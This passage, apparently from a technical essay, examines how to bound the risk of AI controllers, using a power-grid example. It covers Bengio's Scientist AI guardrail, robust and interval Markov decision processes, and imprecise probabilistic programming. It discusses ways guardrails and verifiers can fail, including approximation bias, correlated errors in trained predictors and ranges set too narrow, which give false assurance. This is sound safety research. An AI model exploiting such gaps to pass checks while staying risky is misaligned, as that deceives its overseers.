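A real system would need a posterior over theories far richer than 1,024 lists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Its world model is a neural network that generates causal theories, ideally each in proportion to its posterior probability. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits in its description. A second network, the *inference machine*, answers questions by approximating the average prediction over all the theories.

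The proposal thus relies on averaging mainly because ordinary training can do worse. It can settle on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well and miss a danger that only another explanation predicts. For the old line, the average of 0.026 is a much better warning than the 0.001 from the most probable theory alone.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works can be far easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can compute perfect play. A compact world model might need only modest amounts of real data, and could then generate as many simulated examples as the inference machine needs. They conclude that only computing power would limit the inference machine's accuracy. However, that accuracy is relative to the world model, and simulated examples can't add a cause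 that the model lacks.

Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation because it involves adding up many possibilities. The chance that grass is wet given rain is easy to estimate, but estimating the chance of rain given wet grass means considering every other way the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers. A grid with 50 components that can each work or fail has more than 10¹⁵ possible states, before counting rival theories. *Amortised inference* avoids repeating the sum for each question by training a network once to approximate the answers. GFlowNets, one family of such methods, train a network to generate each theory with probability proportional to a score, here the prior times the probability the theory gives to the data. This doesn't require computing the total score of all theories, and if the training error reached zero, the network would sample from the exact posterior.

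That describes the ideal result. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had tried these methods only on theories that covered narrow domains and were short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. Small errors can also change a safety decision. In the tariff trial, if the exact posterior probability of the 0.4 rate were 2% and the network estimated 1.5%, the guardrail would drop that rate and pass the controller too early.

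Limited computing power also introduces a bias. If a theory's predictions take a lot of computation to work out, the network will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data, and so give it too little weight. Bengio and colleagues accept that this favours approximate theories that work only in certain domains. This is a serious problem for a safety bound, because the network could give a detailed, correct theory of how failures spread through a grid less weight than a crude one that is easier to run. The theorem that protects the true theory's posterior applies only to exact Bayesian updating, so it does not cover the network's approximation.

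### Theories with a limited subject

Standard Bayesian updating also requires every theory to predict all of the data. A good model of transformer failures can't be weighed against other theories unless somebody combines it with models of the weather, customers and everything else the data covers. The 2024 paper listed this as an open problem because a complete theory is usually too large to work with.

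In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen let a model make predictions only when the question falls within its subject. A weather model is active for questions about the weather and makes no prediction about politics. One way to update the models' weights is to redistribute weight only among the active models. Suppose two customer models have weights of 0.3 each and a transformer model has 0.4. The customer models assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 to a weak response, and a weak response occurs. Their weights become 0.48 and 0.12, and the transformer model keeps its 0.4 because it was inactive.

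Burgess and Cohen report a proof that if the collection includes an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate whenever that model is active. They also state a harm bound that holds with probability 1 − δ at those times. They were still trying to prove that the bound approaches the true risk. If it doesn't, it might stay too cautious forever.

This relaxes the requirement substantially, because the engineers no longer need one theory that is right about the whole world and can check each model separately. But the guarantee no longer holds when no accurate model is active, as with a battery surge that nobody has modelled. Harm can also involve more than one subject, so accurate models of transformer failures and of customer responses are not enough to predict a blackout if the two are related in a way that neither model describes.

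### From an ideal posterior to a trained network

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turn the Scientist AI proposal into a formal safety argument. Their predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, and its training data distinguish facts from claims people made. The argument still requires a correct causal model among the candidates and a positive prior for every candidate. They defend these assumptions by letting models be programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. That makes a positive prior plausible, but the prior for a long program could be far too small for the 2024 bound to be useful.

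They also require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already operated in some past event. The new tariff would meet this condition if customers respond to it out of the same habits that shaped their responses to earlier price changes.

Their guardrail measures how much giving an answer, rather than withholding it, changes the *log-odds* of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose the chance of a fire on the old line is 0.001 if the controller leaves it alone. Using the line raises the average probability to 0.026, which adds about 3.3 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 1 would block it. Log-odds are sensitive to small risks that grow by a large factor. But an action that raised the chance of harm from 0.10 to 0.15 would add only about 0.46 and would pass, although the absolute increase is twice as large. A fixed limit on the probability of harm, such as the grid's 0.006, would need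 a separate check.

The main theorem is about training. Call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than some limit over the whole period of use, compared with never answering. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts from random settings, and C the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then

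P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The inequality follows from simple algebra, since the share in every band is at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors, and that their training method never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can do severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

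Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, R could be far larger. Errors in a neural network can have a common cause, just as one wrong failure rate affects the forecast for every electrical transformer in a fleet. If a single misconception about psychological harm produced all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in 1,000 had it, the share would be at least 1 in 1,000. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that testing could refute a claim that R is small but could not confirm it.

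This theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. The 2024 theorems address the gap between the posterior and the truth, while the 2026 theorem addresses the gap between a trained network and the posterior. To use them together, the engineers would need an upper bound on the network's error. If its estimates were always within 0.001 of the exact posterior probability, they could enforce a limit of 0.006 by requiring an estimate of at most 0.005. Bengio and colleagues recommend such margins but leave measuring the error to future work. They would have the system abstain when uncertainty is large, and their analysis assumes that abstaining is the safe default. That assumption may not hold at an evening peak on the grid, when blocking an order to start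 a reserve power station could itself cause the blackout.

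## Verifying a system against every model in a set

On a power grid, refusing to act has consequences too, so a verifier needs a model of what follows each choice the controller might make. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is one such model. It lists the grid's possible states and the available actions, and gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate.

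A *robust MDP* replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every member. This needs no prior, so nobody has to ask how much prior probability the true theory has. But the calculation doesn't account for how plausible each member is, so people's choice of which distributions to include may determine whether the controller passes.

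Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argues for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on guarantees of this sort. Dalrymple wants a bound on the probability of harm that holds for an infinite family of plausible conditions. Balancing electricity grids is one of the programme's possible early demonstrations.

### Robust value iteration

In an *interval MDP*, each probability has a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the engineers model a three-day cold spell, with one step per day, and the limit on the risk of a blackout during the spell is 0.5%. Under the tariff controller, the ranges are:

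| From | To normal | To stressed | To blackout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.85–0.95 | 0.05–0.15 | 0 |
| Stressed | 0.85–0.95 | 0–0.15 | 0–0.02 |
| Blackout | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The blackout state is *absorbing*, meaning the model never leaves it. The probability of being there after three days is therefore the probability that a blackout has happened by then.

*Value iteration*, a standard way to solve an MDP, works backwards from the end. The robust version uses the worst distribution at every step. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of a blackout within k days, starting from state s. It is 1 for the blackout state, and with no days left it is 0 for the others. Then

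V_{k+1}(s) = min over actions a of [ max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_k(s′) ],

where P(s, a) is the set of distributions over the next state s′. The controller picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that an equation of this form gives the correct worst case if the sets satisfy an independence condition, which interval MDPs meet. Iyengar also identified families of sets for which the calculation takes only modestly more work than for an ordinary MDP.

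With intervals, finding the worst distribution takes little more than sorting. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the procedure, which for blackout risk goes as follows:

1. Sort the possible next states from most to least dangerous, using the values already calculated.
2. Give each its lowest allowed probability.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state up to its upper limit before going on to the next.

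Take the stressed state with two days left. Blackout is the most dangerous next state, with a value of 1. Stressed comes next with 0.02, the worst-case risk for the one day that would then remain, and normal comes last with 0. The lower limits add up to 0.85, all of it for normal, which leaves 0.15 to hand out. Blackout takes 0.02, its maximum, and stressed takes the other 0.13. The worst-case risk is

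0.02 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.0226.

From the normal state, nature (the usual name for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution) gives stressed its maximum of 0.15. With three days left, the risk is therefore

0.15 × 0.0226 + 0.85 × 0.003 = 0.00594,

where 0.003 is the normal state's value with two days left. The table compares these results with a *point model* that uses the middle of the range for three of the transitions: 0.10 for normal to stressed and, from stressed, 0.01 for blackout and 0.90 for normal. That leaves 0.09 for staying stressed, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

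| Days left | Normal, worst case | Stressed, worst case | Normal, point model | Stressed, point model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.26% | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 3 | 0.594% | 2.549% | 0.199% | 1.188% |

Starting from normal, the controller passes the 0.5% limit easily in the point model and fails it in the interval model.

The choice of model can also change which action looks best. Suppose the controller could start a reserve power station whenever the grid is stressed. Long records show that the grid then blacks out the next day with probability 0.015, stays stressed with probability 0.10 and otherwise returns to normal. The reserve station has a higher three-day risk than the tariff in the point model (0.3% against 0.199%) but a lower one in the interval model (0.439% against 0.594%), where it also meets the limit.

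Two of the grid's ranges start at zero, so those transitions may be impossible. This makes no difference over three days. According to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), robust value iteration can handle such ranges directly when computing the probability of reaching a state. Some other requirements are harder to check with these ranges, because nature can then change which states are connected.

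### Rectangularity

Robust value iteration relies on *rectangularity*, the independence condition in Iyengar's proof. It means that the opponent, nature, can choose the transition probabilities for one state and action without limiting its choice for any other. Iyengar accepted that such an opponent is "not always appropriate".

Suppose both main ranges are wide because nobody knows how many households have batteries. Batteries charging overnight make the grid stressed more often, but on a stressed day they can feed power back and prevent a blackout. Let z run from 0 (few batteries) to 1 (many). The chance of going from normal to stressed is then 0.05 + 0.10z, and the chance of going from stressed to blackout is 0.02(1 − z). The interval model combines the highest value of each chance, as though households had many batteries on normal days and few on stressed ones. If z has to be the same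 throughout, the worst case is at about z = 0.24 and the three-day risk is 0.232%. Ignoring the link makes the bound more than two and a half times as high, so a controller that should pass fails.

Verifiers accept this inflation because the general problem is very hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) adapts a proof based on the puzzle of deciding whether a network of places joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. No known method solves this puzzle quickly for every large network. In the proof, a system moves around the network and earns a reward each time it is at the starting place. Nature sets the probabilities of taking each road so as to keep the reward low. The probabilities of entering each place must add up to 1, which links nature's choices at different places and limits how long nature can keep the system away from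 the start. Nature can hold the reward to a certain minimum only if the round trip exists, so a fast way to find the worst case for linked choices would also solve the puzzle quickly.

A compromise called *s-rectangularity* allows links between different actions in the same state, but none between states. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one unknown number affects two actions in opposite ways. Nature can hold the expected reward down to 55 if it picks the number after the action is chosen, but only to 75 if it has to pick first. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that restricting nature like this makes the results less conservative but the problems harder. S-rectangularity wouldn't help with the batteries, whose effects link two different states.

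Rectangularity does have one advantage for safety. It allows the probabilities to take different values each day, so the 0.594% bound still holds if they drift within their ranges during the cold spell.

### From continuous systems to finite models

A real grid's frequency and voltage vary continuously, so no finite list can include every state. Engineers can divide the possible values into regions and treat each region as one state of an interval MDP. Suppose one region covers frequencies from 49.9 to 50.0 hertz, and the engineers sort the possible disturbances into five equally likely groups. For each group, they work out every frequency the grid could reach from anywhere in the region. If two groups always move the grid into the region below and a third group sometimes does, the probability of moving there is between 0.4 and 0.6.

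This range would exist even if the engineers knew the grid's physics perfectly, because the finite model doesn't record where in the region the frequency is. The resulting bound is sound for the continuous system, but it may be loose.

An interval model gives each region a separate probability range, which admits distributions the real system can't produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which one of five equally likely disturbances always takes the system to one of two regions. The two regions together must therefore have a probability of at least 0.2. But each region's range starts at zero, so the interval model allows both to have probability zero at the same time.

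They propose a *set-valued* model, which keeps the probability of each disturbance and lets nature choose only where in the reachable area the system ends up. They prove that, for the same division into regions and disturbances, its bounds are at least as tight as an interval MDP's. Their experiments used a simple wheeled robot, which had to reach a target without entering forbidden areas, and a heating system, which had to keep every room at a safe temperature for 15 steps. The table gives the average guaranteed probability of success and the success rate of the interval model's controller in simulation.

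| System | States | Guaranteed, interval model | Guaranteed, set-valued model | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot, two dimensions | 5,626 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Robot, three dimensions, 37 groups of disturbances | 27,001 | 0.048 | 0.411 | 0.866 |
| Robot, three dimensions, 101 groups | 27,001 | 0.479 | 0.707 | 0.880 |
| Heating, four rooms | 20,737 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

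In the second row, the interval model gave a lower bound of less than 5% on the probability of success for a controller that succeeded in 87% of simulations. Almost all of the gap came from the approximation. Dividing the disturbances more finely raised the bound tenfold with little extra computation, and none of the interval calculations in the table took more than 20 minutes on a single processor thread.

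The number of states is a harder limit. The heating model divides each room's temperature into 12 slices and adds one state for "unsafe", which gives 145 states for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four. Ten rooms would need about 62 billion. Faster software only partly offsets this growth. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) reports tests of a software package on 35 models with up to tens of millions of transitions, and graphics processors made it several orders of magnitude faster on the larger ones. The heating controller was also just a look-up table, far simpler than the AI systems that Dalrymple hopes to make safe.

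Engineers who don't know a system's equations can build the interval model from samples of its behaviour. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for nonlinear systems, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the system's response can change between nearby states. Because the method is conservative, the model may include transitions that never occurred in the data.

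### People as nondeterminism

Engineers have long included people in such models by assigning probabilities to their behaviour. *Probabilistic model checking* is the automatic verification of models that include chance. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes one project that used clinical data to find typical ways diabetes patients use insulin pumps, then checked how each affected blood sugar. Another project converted expert estimates of working conditions in a pharmacy into rates of human error.

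Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion of using nondeterminism for people avoids the need for such numbers, but in its extreme form it would make the grid's bound useless. Suppose a blackout follows whenever customers ignore the tariff on a stressed day, and the model puts no limit on how often they do. Nature then makes them ignore it every time. The grid blacks out unless it stays normal for the first two days, so the worst-case risk is

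1 − 0.85² = 27.75%.

No controller that relied on the tariff could pass. Under the original range, a stressed day leads to a blackout at most 2% of the time. That is a much stronger claim about customers, and the engineers need evidence for it.

A model could limit the possible behaviour without giving it precise probabilities. If the region has ten districts, for example, the model might allow at most two of them to ignore the tariff on a given day. The verifier would then check all 45 pairs, as well as every smaller group. This limit is often easier to defend than a probability, because engineers can design a controller that copes with any two districts ignoring the tariff, but not one that copes with all ten doing so. Still, the limit is an assumption about how people behave, and a television appeal or a rumour about the tariff could make eight districts react in the same way.

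### How wide to make the set

The main difficulty is choosing how wide to make the set. If it is too narrow, the true model may lie outside it, and the certificate can then give false assurance. For example, if the engineers had capped the daily chance of a blackout on a stressed day at 1.5%, the controller would have passed with a bound of 0.447%, although a true chance of 2% could put the risk at 0.594%. If the set is too wide, as with the unrestricted customers, the verifier approves nothing.

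Where there are records, engineers can use a *confidence region*, a set calculated so that it contains the true probabilities with some chosen frequency, such as 95%. If the grid has had n stressed days without a blackout, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a blackout on a stressed day is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), assuming that the days are independent and the chance never changes. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 149 stressed days without a blackout. At nine stressed days a winter, that is nearly 17 winters, and the grid is unlikely to stay the same for so long.

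The amount of data needed also depends on the formula. The 2% limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact probabilities of each possible count. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which is more general, would need about 3,700 stressed days to reach the same limit. Some faster ways to estimate the ranges provide no such guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three estimators for programs that block an AI system's risky actions. All three approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, but only the one based on Hoeffding's inequality gives a statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data.

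A model also has many probabilities, and all their ranges have to be right at once. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* divides the permitted chance of error equally among all transitions. With nine entries in the grid's table, each gets 0.05/9, and the engineers need about 260 stressed days instead of 149. The extra data needed per transition grows slowly with the size of the model, but a large model has many more states to collect data about.

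*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) reduces the data needed by describing a system part by part. Ten components that each work or fail have 1,024 joint states, and a single table of transitions between those states would have about a million unknown probabilities for each action. If each component's next condition depends only on its own state and that of two neighbours, 80 probabilities are enough. This assumes that components fail independently once their present states are known, which could be false if a storm damages several at once.

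Grand-Clément shows that a robust policy is at least as likely to achieve its worst-case result as the set is to contain the truth. A 95% certificate for the grid therefore leaves up to a 5% chance that the set misses the truth, which is ten times the 0.5% limit on blackouts, and the calculation does not bound the risk in that case. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would take 342 stressed days for the one range.

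No amount of data can show that a transition is impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, at the chosen confidence level, every policy its method permits is safe in the real system. But it notes that a confidence interval always leaves some probability for an unseen transition. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 300 visits to a state without a given transition would rule it out at 95% confidence. But this assumption excludes transitions with probabilities below 1%, and safety cases are often about such rare events.

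Another approach is to include every distribution within a certain distance of a single estimate. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, the field that studies such sets, offers many measures of distance, and the choice of measure can matter more than the radius. The L1 distance, for instance, is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the engineers draw an L1 ball of radius 0.02 around each distribution in the point model, nature can move only one percentage point of probability in each state, far less than some of the intervals allow. The three-day bound still rises to 3.17%, because nature can assign that point to a direct transition from normal to blackout, which the interval model excludes. A ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each candidate from the estimate would exclude that transition too, since the divergence is infinite for any candidate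 that gives positive probability to an outcome the estimate gives zero. If a surge in battery charging can black out a normal grid, the L1 ball is the safer choice.

The *Wasserstein distance* also depends on how far probability has to move, so shifting a price by one euro gives a smaller distance than shifting it by a hundred. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses it for electricity prices. A virtual power plant is a group of small generators, batteries and similar devices that an operator runs as one. In this model, the worst-case expected cost is the ordinary estimate plus the radius times the plant's sensitivity to the price. If each extra euro in the price costs the plant ten euros, a radius of two euros adds twenty to the cost. A larger radius protects against bad prices but reduces expected profit. The paper tries four radii, from 0.25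 to 2, and suggests choosing one by testing candidates on past data.

A radius chosen that way means something different from a confidence level. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) distinguishes radii from statistical theory, which make the ball likely to contain the true distribution, from radii chosen by validation or treated as a design setting. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that the theoretical radii can be conservative. For a company trading electricity, a radius that worked well in the past may be good enough. Certifying a system against blackouts is harder, because past data may contain no blackouts to test the radius against.

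The new tariff has no records, so the range has to come from experts. Suppose one expert puts the chance of too weak a response between 0.1 and 0.3, and another puts it between 0.2 and 0.4. The combined range, 0.1 to 0.4, contains the true value if either expert is right, and with that range the controller fails the winter limit of 0.006. The overlap, 0.2 to 0.3, contains the true value only if both are right, and with that range the controller just passes. The wider range is the better choice for a certificate, though neither range carries anything like a 95% guarantee. A trial of the tariff in one district would probably help more than asking more experts.

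### The precision of the boundary

A defender of single probabilities can object that choosing the limits of a set requires an equally precise judgement. Engineers who say they have no basis for choosing 1% as the chance of a blackout on a stressed day have still chosen 2% as its upper limit. The verdict depends on that choice, because the controller would pass with a limit of 1.68% and fail with 1.69%.

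This is true, but the judgement is easier to make safely, because widening a set can never cause the verifier to pass a controller that it would otherwise have failed. Engineers who doubt the 2% can therefore round it up, and at worst they will reject a safe controller. A Bayesian could also choose a pessimistic single number, but this works only when they know which direction is pessimistic. In the battery example, nobody could tell by looking that the worst case was at z = 0.24, so the verifier had to search the whole range.

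The data and the confidence level determine the boundary of a confidence region, so the judgement moves to the choice of level. Regulators can fix that level for every controller before anyone knows which ones it will favour. The choice of 95% or 99.9% is still arbitrary, and confidence regions don't help with ranges that come from experts.

The most useful reply is to report the widest range for which the controller passes. The engineers would state that the controller meets the limit if the daily chance is at most 1.68%, instead of certifying it on the assumption that the chance is at most 2%. If they could also show that the grid becomes stressed after at most 10% of normal days, instead of 15%, the condition would relax to just under 2.5%. Regulators could then judge whether the true figures are comfortably within the range, often without settling on an exact boundary. This works well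 for two or three uncertain numbers. With thousands, nobody could consider every combination, so the engineers would have to decide beforehand which few to vary.

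## Combining chance and ambiguity in one modelling language

Robust value iteration treats the unknowns in different states as unrelated, which in the battery example made the bound on blackouts more than twice as high as it should have been. In a model with three states, an engineer can spot how the unknowns are linked and correct for it by hand. But many people usually work on a large world model, modelling the transformers, the weather and the customers separately and then joining the parts. They need a language in which chance and ambiguity combine consistently, whatever order they join the parts in.

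### What the Safeguarded AI programme asked for

In the first thesis for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple asked for a modelling language that would handle Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". A monad is a fixed way of chaining steps that each return something more complicated than a single answer, such as a probability distribution or a set of possible answers. Dalrymple also wanted models from different fields to work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model, for example, would change demand in a power grid model.

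Dalrymple keeps nondeterminism, although using probabilities for everything would be simpler, because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability distribution, and not even a natural measure of size that would define a uniform one. The numbers between 0 and 1 have a natural measure, length, so one can spread belief evenly over them, but the set of all possible curves of electricity demand over an evening has no equivalent. The engineers could still pick some distribution over curves, and a strict Bayesian would tell them to. But they would have no neutral default, which seems a good enough reason to let modellers leave the distribution unspecified.

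The programme has since changed direction, but its May 2026 thesis, with Nora Ammann as programme director, still calls for a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty". According to its website, the programme's theory teams should together produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages.

### One unknown or two

*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024), which the programme partly funded, uses two very short programs to show why combining chance and ambiguity is difficult. In both, a fair coin picks one of two branches, and an unknown choice then settles the outcome. The first branch ends in red or green, and the second in red or blue.

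On the grid, the coin could stand for the weather, with windy and still evenings equally likely, and the unknown choice could stand for whether customers respond to the tariff. If they respond, the utility gives them a discount, a loss of 1 (red). If they ignore the tariff on a windy evening, there is no loss (green). If they ignore it on a still evening, the controller has to disconnect a district, a loss of 2 (blue).

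In the first program, the two branches share one unknown choice, so customers behave the same way whatever the weather. In the second, each branch has its own.

| Unknown choice | Customers respond | Red | Green | Blue | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | Always | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | Never | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Separate | Always | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate | Only when windy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
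| Separate | Only when still | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate | Never | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Customers might also respond with some unknown probability, so each program allows every mixture of its rows. For the shared choice, the mixtures form a line segment from certain red to an even mix of green and blue, and the expected loss is 1 everywhere on it. For separate choices, the mixtures fill a four-cornered region where the expected loss ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. If a specification limited the expected loss to 1.2, only the program with the shared choice would pass.

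### How ordinary rules erase the difference

Programmers rearrange programs all the time, and so do the tools that check them. Liell-Cock and Staton want three ordinary rules to hold:

1. Two draws that do not depend on each other can happen in either order.
2. A draw that comes before a branch can move inside both branches, and a draw that both branches make can move back out.
3. Adding or removing a draw whose result nobody uses changes nothing.

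The shared program makes the unknown choice and then tosses the coin. Rule 1 allows the coin toss to come first. Rule 2 then moves the unknown choice into the branches, so each branch has its own line of code for it, and nothing in the code shows that both lines refer to the same choice. The result can therefore be called x in one branch and y in the other. Rule 3 adds an unused y to the first branch and an unused x to the second, and rule 2 moves both choices back out of the branches. This gives the program with separate choices, so the two programs are equal in any theory that satisfies all the rules.

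The same rearrangement doesn't change the probabilities when every draw is a coin toss. If customers responded with probability one half, both programs would give red half the time and green and blue a quarter of the time each. Only one branch runs, so it doesn't matter whether the other would have used the same toss. It does matter when the choice is unknown, because the worst answer in one branch may not be the worst in the other.

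A short piece of algebra shows how much goes wrong. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between t and u, and t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between them. Suppose that swapping the two sides makes no difference to either operation. Then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

The first and last steps use the fact that a choice between two identical things does nothing, and the middle step uses rule 1. Together they turn the unknown choice into a fair coin flip. In Knight's urn example, the man who knew only the colours would now have evidence for even odds.

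The usual way to combine chance and ambiguity is the *convex powerset* construction, which represents a program by a convex set of distributions, like a credal set. To chain two steps, it picks any distribution from the second step's set for each possible result of the first, then averages the picks using the first step's probabilities. This distinguishes the two programs, so it has to break one of the rules, and it breaks rule 1. Making the unknown choice before the coin toss gives the line segment, while making it afterwards gives the four-cornered region. Liell-Cock and Staton note that this apparently contradicts a lemma that Jacobs published in 2008. Participants at a workshop for the programme called the failure "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming", according to Dalrymple's thesis.

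In the convex powerset, the order of the draws determines whether nature chooses before or after seeing the coin. Modellers sometimes want nature to choose afterwards. *Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (2025) uses convex sets for programs that run several processes at once, where a scheduler decides which process goes next and can react to an earlier coin toss. Similarly, customers may check the weather before deciding whether to respond. But the number of households with batteries does not depend on the coin, and a calculation that lets it vary with the coin gives bounds that are too wide, the same excess caution that rectangularity causes.

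### Naming the unknown choices

Liell-Cock and Staton's solution is to give each unknown choice a name. If A is the set of names, a program with outcomes in X is a function

2^A → D(X),

which gives one ordinary probability distribution for each way of answering the named yes-or-no questions. The shared program has one name and two distributions, and the separate program has two names and four. When rule 2 copies a choice into both branches, the copies keep their name, so calling the result y in one of them no longer makes it a different choice. The algebra stops too, because swapping the sides of a named choice reverses the meaning of its name, and one cannot do that in one place and not in another.

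All three rules then hold. Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that joining parts by name and then working out the set of distributions always gives a subset of what you would get by joining the parts' convex sets. In the grid example, the expected loss is exactly 1 instead of a range from 0.5 to 1.5. They also prove that the theory cannot treat any more programs as equal without confusing different sets of distributions or losing the ability to join parts freely, so no simpler version can forget the names and keep the same benefits.

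Naming would help with the batteries. Suppose the engineers make one unknown choice among 101 levels of battery ownership, from 0% to 100% of the range, and use the result on every day of the cold spell. The worst-case risk of a blackout is then about 0.232%, instead of the 0.594% that robust value iteration gives. A choice between only the two ends of the range understates the risk, at 0.208%, because the worst case lies in between.

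Giving two unknowns the same name is also a claim about the world, and it is risky if false. If customers react to the weather, engineers who assumed a shared choice would certify an expected loss of 1 when it could be 1.5. When in doubt, using separate names is safe because it can only widen the bounds. Modelling customers who react to events could require a separate name for every situation in which they might behave differently.

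Names don't determine whether ordinary random events are independent, either. A post on the research forum LocalCharts, also called *Compositional imprecise probability*, points out several useful ways to combine two sets of distributions, depending on whether one assumes independence. Suppose each of two districts ignores the tariff with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. If they decide independently, the chance that both ignore it is between 0.01 and 0.16. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0 to 0.4. A program that names the two unknown probabilities and then tosses a separate coin for each district gives the narrower range. To allow for a rumour that reaches both districts, the engineers have to write it into the program.

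### From names to working software

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the theory into Imp, a small language written in about 1,200 lines of Haskell code. An Imp program won't compile if two parts of a model that run one after the other use the same name, so a modeller can't link two unknowns by accident. The modeller can add a tag to one part's names to keep them distinct, and to use the same part several times.

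Imp turns each program into a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that merges paths leading to the same result. Coin tosses and unknown choices both become questions in the chart. They differ only in their probabilities, which are fixed for a coin toss but left unspecified for an unknown choice until someone asks for a bound. Existing languages for ordinary probability use such diagrams, so the compiler needs no new techniques.

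There are three ways to fill in the unknowns. The exact method sets each one to certain yes or certain no and tries every combination. It can skip the probabilities in between, as with credal sets. Each extra unknown doubles the work, and Liell-Cock and Staton cite a proof that computing tight bounds is extremely hard in general.

A faster method puts the range 0 to 1 in every blank and does the calculation once. Its bounds always contain the correct answer but can be very loose. For the shared program, it gives red a probability between 0 and 1, and green and blue each a probability between 0 and 0.5. It doesn't account for how these probabilities depend on each other, so it puts the expected loss between 0 and 2, although the true value is exactly 1. In Liell-Cock and Staton's version of this example, with scores of 0, 10 and −10, the method gives a range from −5 to 5 when the correct answer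 is 0.

The remaining method starts every blank at 0.5 and repeatedly adjusts them all in the direction that makes the result worse. It can get stuck at a combination that is bad but not the worst, so a verifier could use it to reject a controller but not to approve one.

The performance test used a version of Ellsberg's urn with up to 15 colours, where each colour after the third adds another unknown choice. With 15 colours there are 13 unknown choices, so the exact method must try 8,192 combinations. The time for the other two methods grew much more slowly, but the step-by-step search was accurate only up to nine colours. The released version of the software, *imp-ppl* (Liell-Cock, 2026), added a method that first works out a formula for the result in terms of the blanks. According to the documentation, this method scales exponentially, at the same rate as trying every combination.

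These models are small. If the grid's engineers gave customers a separate unknown choice at each of 90 evening peaks, there would be about 10²⁷ combinations. Robust value iteration can handle 90 peaks easily because it doesn't track links between them. Names give tighter bounds, but they don't avoid the difficulty with linked choices shown in Grand-Clément's proof. Names are most useful when a few important unknowns affect many parts of a model.

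### Learning from observations

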